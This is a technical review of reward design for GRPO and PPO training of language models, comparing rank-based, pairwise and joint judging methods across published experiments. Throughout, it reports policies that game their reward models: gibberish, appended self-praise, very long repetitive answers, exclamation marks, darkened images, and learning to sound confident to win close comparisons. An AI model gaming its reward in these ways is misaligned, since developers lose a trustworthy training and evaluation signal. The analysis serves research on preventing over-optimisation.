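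Suppose a question has only two possible answers, the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, and $\beta$ is 0.04, which was the default in TRL, a widely used training library. If one answer scores 0.01 points higher, the standard objective would raise its probability to 56%. A stationary GRPO policy gives it a probability of 98% with groups of two and over 99.9% with very large groups, whether the lead is 0.01 points or 10. Even if the reference policy gave that answer a probability of only 1%, GRPO with groups of two would raise it to 96%.

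At this setting, the KL penalty therefore offers little protection against a rare response that the reward model overrates. This result describes where training would end if it ran to completion, and the analysis leaves out clipping. In practice, a group of eight rarely contains a response with a probability of 1 in 1,000, so training may run for a long time before the response is sampled.

A judge with random noise behaves differently from a reward model that always returns the same score. If the better answer wins only 60% of comparisons, its margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the analysis for groups of two uses $\beta/0.2$ in place of $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.04, the policy gives the better answer 91% of the time instead of 98%. Answers that are close in quality get mixed verdicts, so how often each one wins still gives some information about the size of the lead.

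By the same analysis, ranking makes GRPO optimise the chance of winning at every group size, whereas ordinary GRPO does so only in groups of two and moves towards a rescaled average reward as groups grow. The rank advantage that Choi and colleagues use is twice the difference between the share of other responses that a response beats and the share it loses to. Its expected value is therefore twice that of ordinary GRPO's advantage in a group of two, whatever the group's size, and larger groups only make the estimate less noisy. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as Baldo and colleagues do, instead makes GRPO's reward term match that of standard RLHF.

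The reward model decides which response wins, so a policy can win more often without writing better responses. Zhu and colleagues prove that after each update the new policy wins at least half its comparisons with the old one, assuming unlimited samples and no penalty for leaving the reference policy. For a second version of their method, which weights each comparison by how likely the reference policy was to produce the opponent, they prove that the win rate against the reference policy never falls. Both results concern wins according to the reward model, so a policy that had just learned to write the spurious response from the group of eight would satisfy them. In practice the weighting made little difference. The average win rate on dialogue was 65.4% with it and 65.0% without it.

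### Experiments that also changed the size of the advantages

Choi and colleagues compared their rank-based method, GOPO, with GRPO on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, chatting and following instructions. Each step used 128 prompts with eight responses per prompt, and both methods used the same reward models. For summaries and chat, GPT-5 compared responses from the two policies on five criteria, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and the majority decided the winner.

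GOPO's reward rose faster in every experiment and typically reached GRPO's final level in about half the steps. GOPO's responses also did better than GRPO's when GPT-5 compared them, though the advantage was smaller. For the 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO's win rate averaged 57% on summaries and 53% on chat across eight checkpoints and three sampling temperatures.

These comparisons are at equal numbers of training steps, and GOPO takes bigger steps. The mean square of GRPO's advantages is always 1, while that of GOPO's is

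$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

This is 1.71 for a group of eight, so a typical GOPO advantage is about 1.31 times as large as a typical GRPO advantage. Choi and colleagues derive this ratio, and their measurements show that KL divergence rises faster under GOPO. For the two larger models, they stopped training when GOPO reached a fixed limit on KL divergence. By then GRPO had moved less far from the starting policy.

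GOPO's higher reward is not evidence of less over-optimisation, because the validation reward comes from the same reward model as the training reward, applied to new prompts. A policy that exploits the reward model would raise both. Comparing the policies at equal proxy reward is more useful. Choi and colleagues compared the finished GRPO policy's responses with GOPO's responses at the step where GOPO matched GRPO's final validation reward. GOPO won between 50% and 53% of the time. If ranking had made the policy exploit the reward model less, GOPO should have been clearly better. The result fits a simpler explanation, that GOPO mostly trains faster.

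The results for summaries by the 4-billion-parameter model support this explanation. GOPO won 56% of comparisons during the first 40% of training and 50% during the last 30%. For the other two model sizes, however, it was still winning about 56% at the end, so speed may not be the full explanation. Running GRPO with its advantages multiplied by 1.31 and plotting both methods against KL divergence would each help show whether it is.

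The experiment meets two of the five conditions for a fair test, since GPT-5 was independent of the training reward and both sides used the same reward model. It doesn't establish that the baseline had passed its peak, because GPT-5 compared the two policies only with each other, and they could both have been improving or both declining. The researchers sampled responses with several random seeds, but that doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. On the instruction-following task, a program checked constraints such as avoiding commas, and GOPO's best checkpoint scored higher than GRPO's at every temperature, but best-checkpoint scores don't show whether performance later declined.

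GPRS changes the size of the advantages in the other direction. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, with four responses per prompt. They also tested REINFORCE++, which standardises rewards across the whole batch and not within each group. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained policy's responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning:

| Method | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama | Dialogue, Pythia |
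|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52.5% | 57.6% | 55.1% | 56.0% |
| REINFORCE++ | 51.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| GPRS | 59.6% | 66.5% | 65.7% | 64.3% |

GPRS beat GRPO by 7 to 11 points. During dialogue training with Llama, GRPO and REINFORCE++ raised the reward model's score sharply, but answers became very long and often repetitive. GPRS kept answers shorter. GRPO could damage the policy so severely that, when asked when to visit Hawaii, it wrote about how shops process card payments. GPRS also gave steadier results across reward models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

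The centred win rates in a group of four are 0.375, 0.125, −0.125 and −0.375. Their typical size (the root mean square) is 0.28, compared with 1 for GRPO. Both methods used a KL coefficient of 0.05, so the KL penalty was about 3.6 times as strong relative to the reward for GPRS, equivalent to a coefficient of 0.18 in GRPO. These runs used the Adam optimiser, which rescales gradients. This offsets much of the difference in step size but does not change the balance between reward and penalty.

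A stronger KL penalty would by itself keep answers shorter and the raw reward lower, and make the result less sensitive to a poor reward model. Zhu and colleagues attribute these effects to comparisons, but their experiment can't separate the two causes. REINFORCE++ also came within a point of GPRS in two of the four settings without any comparisons. On mathematics problems, where answers were scored only as right or wrong, GPRS averaged 47.4% and GRPO 47.0%. There is little reason to expect a larger difference, because a reward with only two values has no unreliable gaps to discard.

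Fu and colleagues ran a broader test with PPO. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, on about 33,000 prompts, using a reward model that picked the preferred response about 70% of the time. They then compared several ways of transforming the reward. DeepSeek-V3 judged the results after one pass through the data, both as a win rate against the starting policy, adjusted for length, and as a score out of ten on MT-Bench:

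| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, before PPO | 50.0% | 4.6 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Standardised with a running mean and deviation | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| Clipped to within one deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 1.3 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 using the running extremes | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| Preference probability against reference answers | 70.8% | 5.1 |

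The baseline policy, trained on raw scores, had clearly passed its peak. When asked to help with slides about microchips in aerospace, it produced strings of impressive words such as "captivating cosmic threads". PAR prevented this collapse, and one reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

The fifth row complicates the explanation. At any given moment, rescaling the scores to between 0 and 1 changes neither their order nor the relative size of the gaps between them, yet it produced nearly the whole improvement. A likely reason is that it shrinks the reward relative to the KL penalty. PAR does this too, because the sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so the KL coefficient of 0.005 acted like a coefficient of at least 0.02 on raw scores. In a separate test with ordinary rewards, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also lowered the proxy reward and improved the win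 rate.

PAR may still have an advantage, because in a second pass through the data the policy trained on rescaled rewards declined and the PAR policy did not. Fu and colleagues also compared the preference probability with the win rate as judged by DeepSeek-V3. The two rose together until the probability reached about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of 1.4 points over the reference answer. Beyond that point the relationship weakened and a higher score no longer reliably meant a better response, which supports ignoring the size of large leads.

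The PAR paper's explanation is that PPO's value model has trouble learning to predict very large rewards and then produces unstable advantages. The paper proves that bounding the reward limits the variance of the value model's target to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With the paper's setting of 0.999, that limit is a million, so the theorem by itself explains little. The training curves are better evidence, because the value model's loss was much steadier with PAR.

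### Experiments that held the size of the advantages fixed

GRPO provides a cleaner test of PAR because it has no value model and standardises rewards within each group. This standardisation cancels any uniform shrinking of the reward, leaving only the change in the relative gaps between rewards. Fu and colleagues ran this test on four base models with a dialogue dataset, using groups of five responses and GPT-5-nano as the judge.

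With Llama3.1-8B, GRPO on raw scores over-optimised. Between about 1,700 and 4,200 steps, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate against the starting policy fell from about 68% to 52%. With PAR, the proxy reward and win rate also diverged, but the win rate ended near 62%. For the two Gemma2 models, raw scores and PAR behaved similarly. For Qwen3-4B, raw scores did slightly better, with a final win rate of 84% against 81% for PAR.

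The Llama result is the best evidence from language models that changing the relative gaps between scores can reduce over-optimisation, because both sides of the comparison used the same reward model, the judge was independent, and the baseline had passed its peak. To check judges of this kind, two of the researchers rated 200 comparisons from a PPO run. They preferred the policy's response 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to GPT-5-nano's 68.5%, but agreed with GPT-5-nano on only about three-quarters of the comparisons.

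The evidence is still thin. The test set had only 256 prompts, so the final ten-point difference has a standard error of up to about four points, before allowing for variation between training runs. The curves show progress by training step rather than by KL divergence. The raw-score policy had a win rate of 68% before it declined, above PAR's final 62%, so a developer who stopped at the right moment would have done better with raw scores than with a full run of PAR. Fu and colleagues accept that PAR does little for the best checkpoint, and say its main benefit is to make the choice of when to stop less critical.

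PAR has a weaker effect in GRPO than in PPO because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward. In PPO, once every response easily beats the reference answers, all the rewards are close to 1 and little remains to be gained. In GRPO, suppose four responses score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference answer. Their preference probabilities run from 0.982 to 0.999, but standardising turns these into advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. Training therefore still pushes the policy towards higher scores in the range where they have stopped indicating quality. Comparing responses with more recent answers, instead of fixed ones from the reference policy, would keep the sigmoid from saturating, but the policy could then go on raising its score without limit.

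The other test that held the size of the advantages fixed comes from image generation, so it is only indirect evidence about language models. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, an open image model, with groups of eight images per prompt. Training on scores from the reward model UnifiedReward made the images drift towards an unnaturally dark style while the scores kept rising. With another reward model, HPSv2, the images became heavily oversaturated after about 160 steps.

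Their proposed method asks a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, to compare every pair of images in the group. Each image's reward is its win rate,

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \mathbf{1}[\text{image } i \text{ beats image } j]$$

and GRPO then standardises the win rates within the group. They argue that win rates help because they are more spread out than scores, but standardising sets the spread to the same value in either case, so win rates do not shrink the updates from near-tied groups.

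This method changes both the reward model and how its output is used. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a control that kept the UnifiedReward scores and only converted them into win rates. Their benchmark, UniGenBench, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images contain the details requested in each of 600 prompts. GenEval, an older benchmark, tests whether images contain the right objects in the right places.

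| Training | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from a pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

The control is the closest of these experiments to a fair test of ranking. Both policies were trained with the same reward model, standardising gave their advantages the same mean square, and the baseline visibly suffered from reward hacking. Converting scores to win rates greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. The win-rate policy also had a higher average UnifiedReward score on the test prompts (3.20 against 3.14), so the improvement didn't come from optimising the proxy less.

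Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons are the key to stable training, but their quality measurements support a more modest claim. The control improved on raw scores by 0.70 points on UniGenBench and 0.85 on GenEval. These are single results, and differences this small could come from variation between runs. The reduced colour drift is more convincing, but it rests on looking at images rather than on a measured curve of quality against KL divergence.

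The full method was fairly robust to random errors. Reversing 10% of the pairwise verdicts during training lowered its UniGenBench score from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the result with UnifiedReward scores. Random reversals partly average out over the seven comparisons each image receives, so the test doesn't cover consistent errors, such as a preference for dark images. Comparing every pair takes longer. With groups of eight, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3. With groups of 16, which have 120 pairs each, it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

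The control accounts for 12% of the full method's 5.84-point lead over UnifiedReward scores on UniGenBench and 26% of its 3.25-point lead on GenEval. The rest came from replacing a model that scores images one at a time with one that compares them in pairs.

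## Judging responses side by side

Turning pointwise scores into ranks or win rates adds no information. A judge that reads several responses together has more information because it can compare them. If one answer to a medical question mentions a dangerous drug interaction and three others don't, the judge can notice an omission that is easy to miss when reading any of the three alone.

Reading responses together also applies one standard to all of them. Suppose a judge gives response $i$ the score

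$$s_i = q_i + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $q_i$ is its quality, $b$ is how lenient the judge happens to be on that call, and $\varepsilon_i$ is other noise. If each response gets its own call, $b$ differs between responses and can decide which one comes out ahead. In a joint call every response gets the same $b$, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean.

The drawback is that the verdict on a response now depends on the other responses in the comparison. It can change with the order in which the judge reads them, and a superficial difference can affect a comparison more than it would affect scores given separately.

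### Preferences that no score can represent

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) removes the reward model. A judge compares several outputs from the policy, and each output's win rate becomes its reward. These win rates can reflect preferences that no set of scores could produce.

If people choose answer A over B, B over C, and C over A, no reward model can match all three preferences, because that would require $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. Such a cycle can arise even when every labeller is consistent. If a third of them rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes.

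With equal data on each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score. In a real dataset, chance will put one of them slightly ahead. If A leads the others by 0.1 points, $\beta$ is 0.02, and the reference policy gives all three equal probability, then the optimal policy chooses A 99% of the time, although two-thirds of people prefer C to A.

Win rates avoid this. In a group with one each of A, B and C, every answer beats one of the others and loses to one, so all three have a win rate of 1/2 and GRPO doesn't change the policy. If the policy gives A too often, a group might contain A, A, B and C. Counting a tie as half a win, C then has a win rate of 0.67, A has 0.50 and B has 0.33, so the update favours C and counters the excess of A. Once C becomes common, B starts to win more, and the policy may keep cycling among the three. Swamy and colleagues prove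 that the average of the policies over the run approaches a minimax winner, a mix of answers that no other policy beats more than half the time, which here is one third of each. The guarantee doesn't cover the final policy, which is the one developers usually keep.

Their experiments used small choice problems and simulated control tasks, such as steering a four-legged robot, but no language models. With cyclic preferences over three options, their method found the minimax winner almost exactly, while a policy trained on a reward model typically settled on a single option. When a true reward determined the preferences, their method learned at least as fast as one with a continually updated reward model. But when the researchers reversed some preferences at random, it did noticeably worse on some tasks. A reward model pools many comparisons, which averages out some of the noise, whereas a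 win rate is calculated from only a few.

It's unclear how often real preferences form cycles. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Judge Once*, collected about 94,000 human comparisons of answers that 19 models gave to 497 questions about videos. To get a consistent ranking for each question, they had to discard 22% of the preferences. But they had only about one judgement for each pair of answers, and noise alone produces cycles. If people chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three answers would form cycles.

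### Ways to compare a group

A developer who wants to use comparisons in GRPO has to choose how many responses the judge reads at once.

| Design | Judge calls, group of 8 | Judge calls, group of 16 | Result for each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each response alone | 8 | 16 | Score |
| Compare every pair | 28 | 120 | Win rate |
| Compare with one random member of the group | 7 | 15 | Win or loss |
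| Rank four at a time | 2 | 4 | Place from 1 to 4 |
| Score or rank the whole group together | 1 | 1 | Score or place |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls needed for pairwise comparison. Calls also differ in length, since a judge that reads eight essays at once has a lot of text to process. Knockout tournaments fall between comparing every pair and comparing each response with one member of the group.

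Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, use a random member of the group as the reference. Their judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compares two pieces of writing by setting out criteria suited to them, writing a critique, and giving each a score from 0 to 10. Every response that beats the reference gets an advantage of 1, and the rest get −1. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes this as keeping the signal quality of pairwise evaluation while computation grows only in proportion to the group's size.

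The signal is coarser, however. Averaged over all possible references, the advantage rises evenly with a response's rank, as it does when scores are converted to ranks, but in any single step the best response and one that barely beats the reference get the same advantage. A filter adds to this effect by dropping prompts on which nearly every response wins or nearly every response loses. With groups of 16 and a consistent judge, this happens when the reference is among the best four or the worst three. In the remaining prompts, the top four responses always win, so a response that the judge greatly overrates gets no more advantage than the fourth best.

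*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) compares each response with a fixed ground-truth answer. Jia, Yang and colleagues considered using a good response from an earlier step as the reference, but rejected the idea because the policy soon surpasses that response.

### Order and contrast

When Jia, Yang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,000 pairs of texts in both orders, it scored the first text higher about 60% of the time. An unbiased judge would do so half the time. Their own judge, fine-tuned only on pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders, at first favoured the second text. They then trained it further with rewards for correct verdicts on pairs in balanced order, and the share of verdicts for the first text settled near 50%. Because that figure is an average, a judge could still favour the first text on some topics and the second on others.

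Order bias is one of the less dangerous errors if the order is random. The policy can't control where its response appears, so the bias makes the reward noisier without leading the policy towards any particular kind of answer. Judging both orders and averaging the results removes much of the bias.

Contrast is a bigger worry because the policy can exploit it. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave lower-quality answers distracting features that language-model judges favour. This flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores.

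Part of that gap may come from the form of the verdict. Suppose two answers both deserve a 7, but one has a confident tone that adds an undeserved 0.3 to the judge's estimate. A judge that scores each answer alone in whole points may well give both a 7, while a judge that has to pick a winner picks the confident one. In training, two equal scores don't push the policy towards either answer, but a narrow win gets the same reward as a decisive one. If confident answers win most close comparisons, the policy will learn to sound confident. Changing the order of the answers or repeating the comparison won't help, because every comparison shares the same bias.

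### A pairwise judge in training

Jia, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B-Base, a model with no previous fine-tuning, against their pairwise judge. They also trained the same base model with ordinary GRPO against a reward model that scored each response on its own. The pairwise judge was less accurate than this reward model on two sets of human preferences about writing, at 57.5% and 54.8% compared with 64.7% and 62.8%. It still produced the better policy, which scored 3.84 on 211 in-house prompts, compared with 2.83 for the policy trained on pointwise scores, when a separate reward model fitted to human annotations rated both.

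The policy trained on pointwise scores had visibly learned to exploit its reward. Parts of its output were gibberish, and it appended long explanations of how well it had met the request. These explanations averaged 417 units of text per response, against 58 for the policy trained on comparisons. Yet on WritingBench, a public benchmark graded by a language model, the pointwise policy scored 8.87 out of 10, above both the comparison policy (8.29) and Qwen3-32B-Instruct, a finished chat model of the same size (8.64).

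The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of comparing responses. The pairwise judge wrote out its reasoning and the reward model didn't, the two learned from different amounts of data, and only the pairwise judge's verdicts were converted into wins and losses. Converting the reward model's own scores into wins and losses against a random reference would have separated the effect of that conversion from the effects of the other differences.

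The difference also shrank when training began from a fine-tuned model, the more common starting point. When people compared the resulting policies on 166 prompts, the policy trained on comparisons won 28 times, lost 18 and tied 120. If the two policies were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

### A ranking model and its training data

*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested both score conversion and joint reading on the same writing task. Its ranking model is a language model with a final layer that predicts the order of four responses. For a group of eight, it ranks two sets of four. The rewards are evenly spaced by rank, as in GOPO, but run from 1 for first place to 0 for last.

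Splitting the group can put responses in the wrong order, because the best response in a weak set of four gets the same rank as the best in a strong set. The two best of eight responses land in the same set of four 43% of the time. The second best then ranks below a worse response that came first in the other set, unless another rule, such as a preference for shorter answers, changes the order.

The policy was a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained with GRPO and scored out of 100 on WritingBench. Skywork and URM are existing 8-billion-parameter reward models that score responses one at a time.

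| Training | WritingBench |
|---|---|
| None | 70.06 |
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 70.90 |
| GRPO, Skywork scores | 72.88 |
| GRPO, Skywork ranks | 73.64 |
| GRPO, URM scores | 73.12 |
| GRPO, URM ranks | 74.71 |
| GRPO, new ranking model | 81.33 |

Ranking the existing scores added 0.76 points with the Skywork reward model and 1.59 with URM. It helped with both reward models in all six of the benchmark's domains, which range from law to advertising. This is fairly clean evidence that converting scores to ranks helps, because the reward model stayed the same in each comparison, though each figure appears to come from a single policy.

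The new ranking model added another 6.6 points to the better of those results. This gain may not be due to joint reading alone, because the ranking model also had different training data. Niu and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from Dolphin-R1, a public dataset, and had models of varying sizes answer them. They ranked correct answers above incorrect ones and used an existing pointwise reward model to set the order within each class. Where that reward model had put an incorrect answer above a correct one, they discarded its scores and used a stronger language model to produce the ranking.

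A model trained on such data could learn to recognise what separates a large model's answers from a small model's. That would be very useful for improving a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, and a pointwise model could learn it too. The obvious control is a pointwise reward model trained on the same rankings, with its scores converted to ranks in the same way. Without it, we can't tell how much of the 6.6-point gain comes from the data and how much from joint reading. The data probably explain much of it, because the gain is large and the other comparisons with matched data show little benefit from joint reading for text.

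It is also unclear whether the writing improved as much as the score did. WritingBench's own critic model assigned the score, and the gibberish policy in *Writing-Zero* shows that a high score on this benchmark can be misleading. Human ratings of the policy that scored 81.33, or grades from an unrelated judge, would help answer this.

An experiment on mathematics gives a further reason for caution. The reward combined correctness with rank, so the policy could still learn from groups in which every answer was correct. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 36.3% with ordinary GRPO, 38.0% with the ranking model, and 37.5% when the researchers kept correct answers above incorrect ones but otherwise ranked them at random. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the ranking model's judgement of quality. In another test, on eight benchmarks, the method led GRPO by 1.0 point with groups of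 eight but had no lead with groups of 16.

### One pass over all the responses

Yang and colleagues built a reward model that scores a whole group in one pass. Their work is multimodal, meaning that prompts include images or videos. The model receives the prompt followed by all the responses, with a marker between them, and a small network turns the internal state at the end of each response into a score. The training loss is

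$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r_{\text{best}}}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{r_i}}$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. With more, it trains the model only to identify the best one, although GRPO later uses all the scores.

Like most language models, this one processes text from left to right, so its score for the first response can't take the others into account, while its score for the last can. Shuffling the responses during training discourages the model from consistently favouring any position, but it still scores whichever response comes first without comparing it with the others.

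One experiment compared joint and pointwise scoring by training both versions of two 4-billion-parameter models on the same 73,000 examples. Averaged over six benchmarks, joint scoring raised accuracy from 54.0% to 64.8% for Molmo2 but only from 63.0% to 65.1% for Qwen3-VL. For Qwen3-VL, joint scoring was 7 to 9 points more accurate at picking the best of four responses, but less accurate on all three benchmarks of image pairs. The benefit evidently depends on both the base model and the number of responses. Joint scoring was also up to 3.9 times as fast with four responses to a video, because the model processed the video only once.

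They then trained Molmo2 as a policy using GRPO with groups of four. On WildVision, which measures how often a judge prefers the policy's answers about images, the starting policy had a win rate of 54.6%.

| Reward model | Weights trained | Learning rate | KL coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | All language weights | $10 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.05 | WildVision 60.2% |
| Pointwise | Small added set | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.02 | WildVision 55.8% |
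| Pointwise | Larger added set | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.02 | Only exclamation marks |
| Pointwise | All language weights | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.02 | Hallucination rate up from 39.6% to 52.1% |
| Pointwise | All language weights | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.5 | WildVision 53.4% |

Two of the four pointwise settings led to reward hacking. Yang and colleagues conclude that comparative rewards avoid this instability entirely, but the table does not support so strong a claim. None of the pointwise runs used the same combination of learning rate and KL coefficient as the joint run, and both runs with hacking had a weaker KL penalty. The experiment also used Molmo2, for which pointwise scoring was far less accurate than joint scoring. Repeating it with Qwen3-VL, for which the two were nearly equal in accuracy, would show more clearly whether joint scoring itself prevents hacking.

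A general-purpose judge can also compare a whole group of answers without special training, though not every model does this well. Yang and colleagues asked judges to find the best of four answers about an image, either directly or by comparing all six pairs. GPT-5 was right 87.5% of the time when choosing directly and 87.1% with pairs. Choosing directly was less accurate for InternVL3-78B, an open model (52.1%, against 65.0% with pairs), and for R1-Reward, a model trained to compare pairs (40.0%, against 58.8%).

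### The same judge, alone and side by side

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026) kept the judge the same in another multimodal experiment, reported in *Prioritizing the Best*. They used image questions with checkable answers. Training on correctness alone had made a 7-billion-parameter model more likely to give a right answer after reasoning that led to a different one, so they had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, assess the reasoning as well.

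1. The policy writes eight responses, and a program checks the answers. Each correct response gets 1 point, and incorrect ones get 0.
2. The judge reads all the correct responses together and sorts them into tiers, with ties allowed.
3. Each correct response gets its win rate against the other correct ones, counting a tie as half a win, minus the average win rate.
4. GRPO uses the sum of the two rewards.

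If the judge ranks response A first, B and C tied for second, and D last, their rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. The ranking can therefore never place an incorrect response above a correct one.

In the pointwise version, the same judge read each response alone and added a score between 0 and 1. The policy answered 47.4% of 2,500 test questions correctly and with consistent reasoning when training rewarded only correct answers, 52.3% with pointwise scores and 54.7% with joint ranking. Results varied somewhat with the formula used to convert ranks to rewards, from 53.2% to 54.7% across four formulas.

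The comparison between 52.3% and 54.7% uses the same judge, but pointwise scoring also rewarded incorrect responses, while joint ranking rewarded only correct ones. Under pointwise scoring, a wrong answer with polished reasoning could receive nearly as much reward as a right answer with poor reasoning. Isolating the effect of reading responses together would require both versions to judge only the correct ones.

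The researchers also tested how consistent the rewards were by having the judge assess the same responses four times, using 500 prompts with eight responses each. The average variance of a response's reward was 0.026 with pointwise scores and 0.016 with joint ranking, which correspond to typical deviations of 0.16 and 0.13. This fits the idea that judging responses together removes variation in the judge's leniency.

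Some of the reduction in variance may be automatic, however, because joint ranking always gives incorrect responses a ranking reward of zero, which can't vary between repeats. If half the responses were incorrect and the average included them, the variance among correct responses would be 0.032, higher than with pointwise scoring. Low variance also isn't enough to show that a judge is good, since a judge that declared every group a tie would have no variance. The lower variance doesn't conflict with the result from Tripathi and colleagues, since a shared bias doesn't vary between repeats.

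### The case for pointwise judges

Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *IRPM* for keeping pointwise scoring and using comparisons only to train the judge. They object that comparing many pairs takes a lot of computation, and that when a judge reads responses together, each score depends on which other responses are in the set. The second objection matters little within one GRPO group, but it matters to a developer who splits a group or wants to reuse a score elsewhere.

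Their judge reads one response, writes a critique and gives a score. For each training pair from preference data, it scores the preferred response four times and the rejected one four times. Each score for the preferred response earns 1 point if it is above the rejected response's average, and −1 otherwise. Each score for the rejected response earns 1 point if it is below the preferred response's average, and −1 otherwise. For some pairs, the difference must also meet a margin. When the researchers rewarded larger gaps between scores without limit, the judge kept widening them until training collapsed.

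They trained different kinds of 32-billion-parameter judge on the same 21,000 preference pairs:

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model, pointwise | 74.3% | 68.9% | 71.6% |
| Judge that writes a critique, pointwise | 79.6% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Judge that writes its reasoning, pairwise | 84.3% | 71.1% | 77.7% |

Switching from a bare score to a written critique, together with the new training method, added 5.5 points. Reading two responses together added only 0.6 points on average, with a gain on one benchmark and a loss on the other. Studies that compare a reasoning pairwise judge with an ordinary reward model may therefore mostly measure the benefit of reasoning.

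Pointwise scoring takes much less computation than comparing many pairs. One pairwise method compared each of eight responses with four others, which took 32 judge calls per prompt, while pointwise scoring took eight. In a timed comparison with RM-R1, another pairwise judge, pointwise scoring cut judging time from 560 to 210 seconds per training step. The saving applies mainly to designs that compare many pairs. Comparing responses with a random reference takes about as many calls as pointwise scoring, and ranking them jointly takes fewer. Niu and colleagues measured 79.1 GPU hours per 100 training steps with their ranking model and 85.5 with a pointwise reward model.

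A developer can also use the saved calls to score each response several times. Song and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy and tested it on parts of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 54.0% with one pointwise score per response, and to 56.6% with the average of four, which was higher than RM-R1's result at the same computational budget. Averaging reduces random noise and breaks ties, which affected 8.2% of comparisons when the judge scored each response once. Because these questions have known answers, the result doesn't depend on another judge's preferences, but it also doesn't show which method is better for writing.

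## Ranking a group by tournament

Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 judge calls, or 56 if the judge reads each pair in both orders. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), which trains a model in moral argument, uses all 56 and counts a pair as a tie if the verdict flips with the order.

If the judge is consistent, many of these comparisons are redundant. Once A has beaten B and B has beaten C, comparing A with C adds nothing. Sixteen well-chosen comparisons are enough to rank eight responses, and seven are enough to find the best. Tournaments reduce the number of calls by skipping redundant comparisons, but real judges make mistakes, and the fewer comparisons each response gets, the more a single mistake can change its reward.

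### A seeded knockout

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a knockout tournament to train agents, which are models that work in several steps and call tools such as web search. A response here includes the agent's reasoning, tool calls and final answer. For a group of eight responses, the method works as follows.

1. The policy writes one response by always choosing the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding. This response is the anchor. The policy writes the other seven by random sampling.
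2. The judge compares each of the seven with the anchor, in both orders, and scores both responses each time. The anchor's own score is its average over the seven comparisons.
3. These scores determine the seeds. Seed 1 plays seed 8, seed 2 plays seed 7, and so on, with seeds 1 and 2 in opposite halves of the bracket so that they can meet only in the final.
4. The winner of each match advances. Responses that go out in the same round take their places according to their total scores so far, including the seeding score.
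5. First place earns a reward of 1 and last place 0, with the others evenly spaced between them. GRPO then standardises these rewards.

Suppose the seeding scores are 8.5 for B, 8 for C, 7.5 for D, 7 for the anchor A, 6.5 for E, 6 for F, 5.5 for G and 5 for H. In the first round, B beats H 8 to 5, F beats D 7 to 6.5, A beats E 7 to 6, and C beats G 8 to 6. In the second round, B beats F 8 to 6.5 and C beats A 8 to 6.5. C then beats B 8 to 7.5 in the final.

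| Place | Response | Seed | Total score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 2 | 32 | 1.00 | 1.53 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 32 | 0.86 | 1.09 |
| 3 | A | 4 | 20.5 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 4 | F | 6 | 19.5 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| 5 | D | 3 | 14 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| 6 | E | 5 | 12.5 | 0.29 | −0.65 |
| 7 | G | 7 | 11.5 | 0.14 | −1.09 |
| 8 | H | 8 | 10 | 0.00 | −1.53 |

For a group of eight, seeding takes seven comparisons and the bracket takes another 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The total of 14 is half the 28 needed to compare every pair. For a group of 16, the tournament takes 30 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 120.

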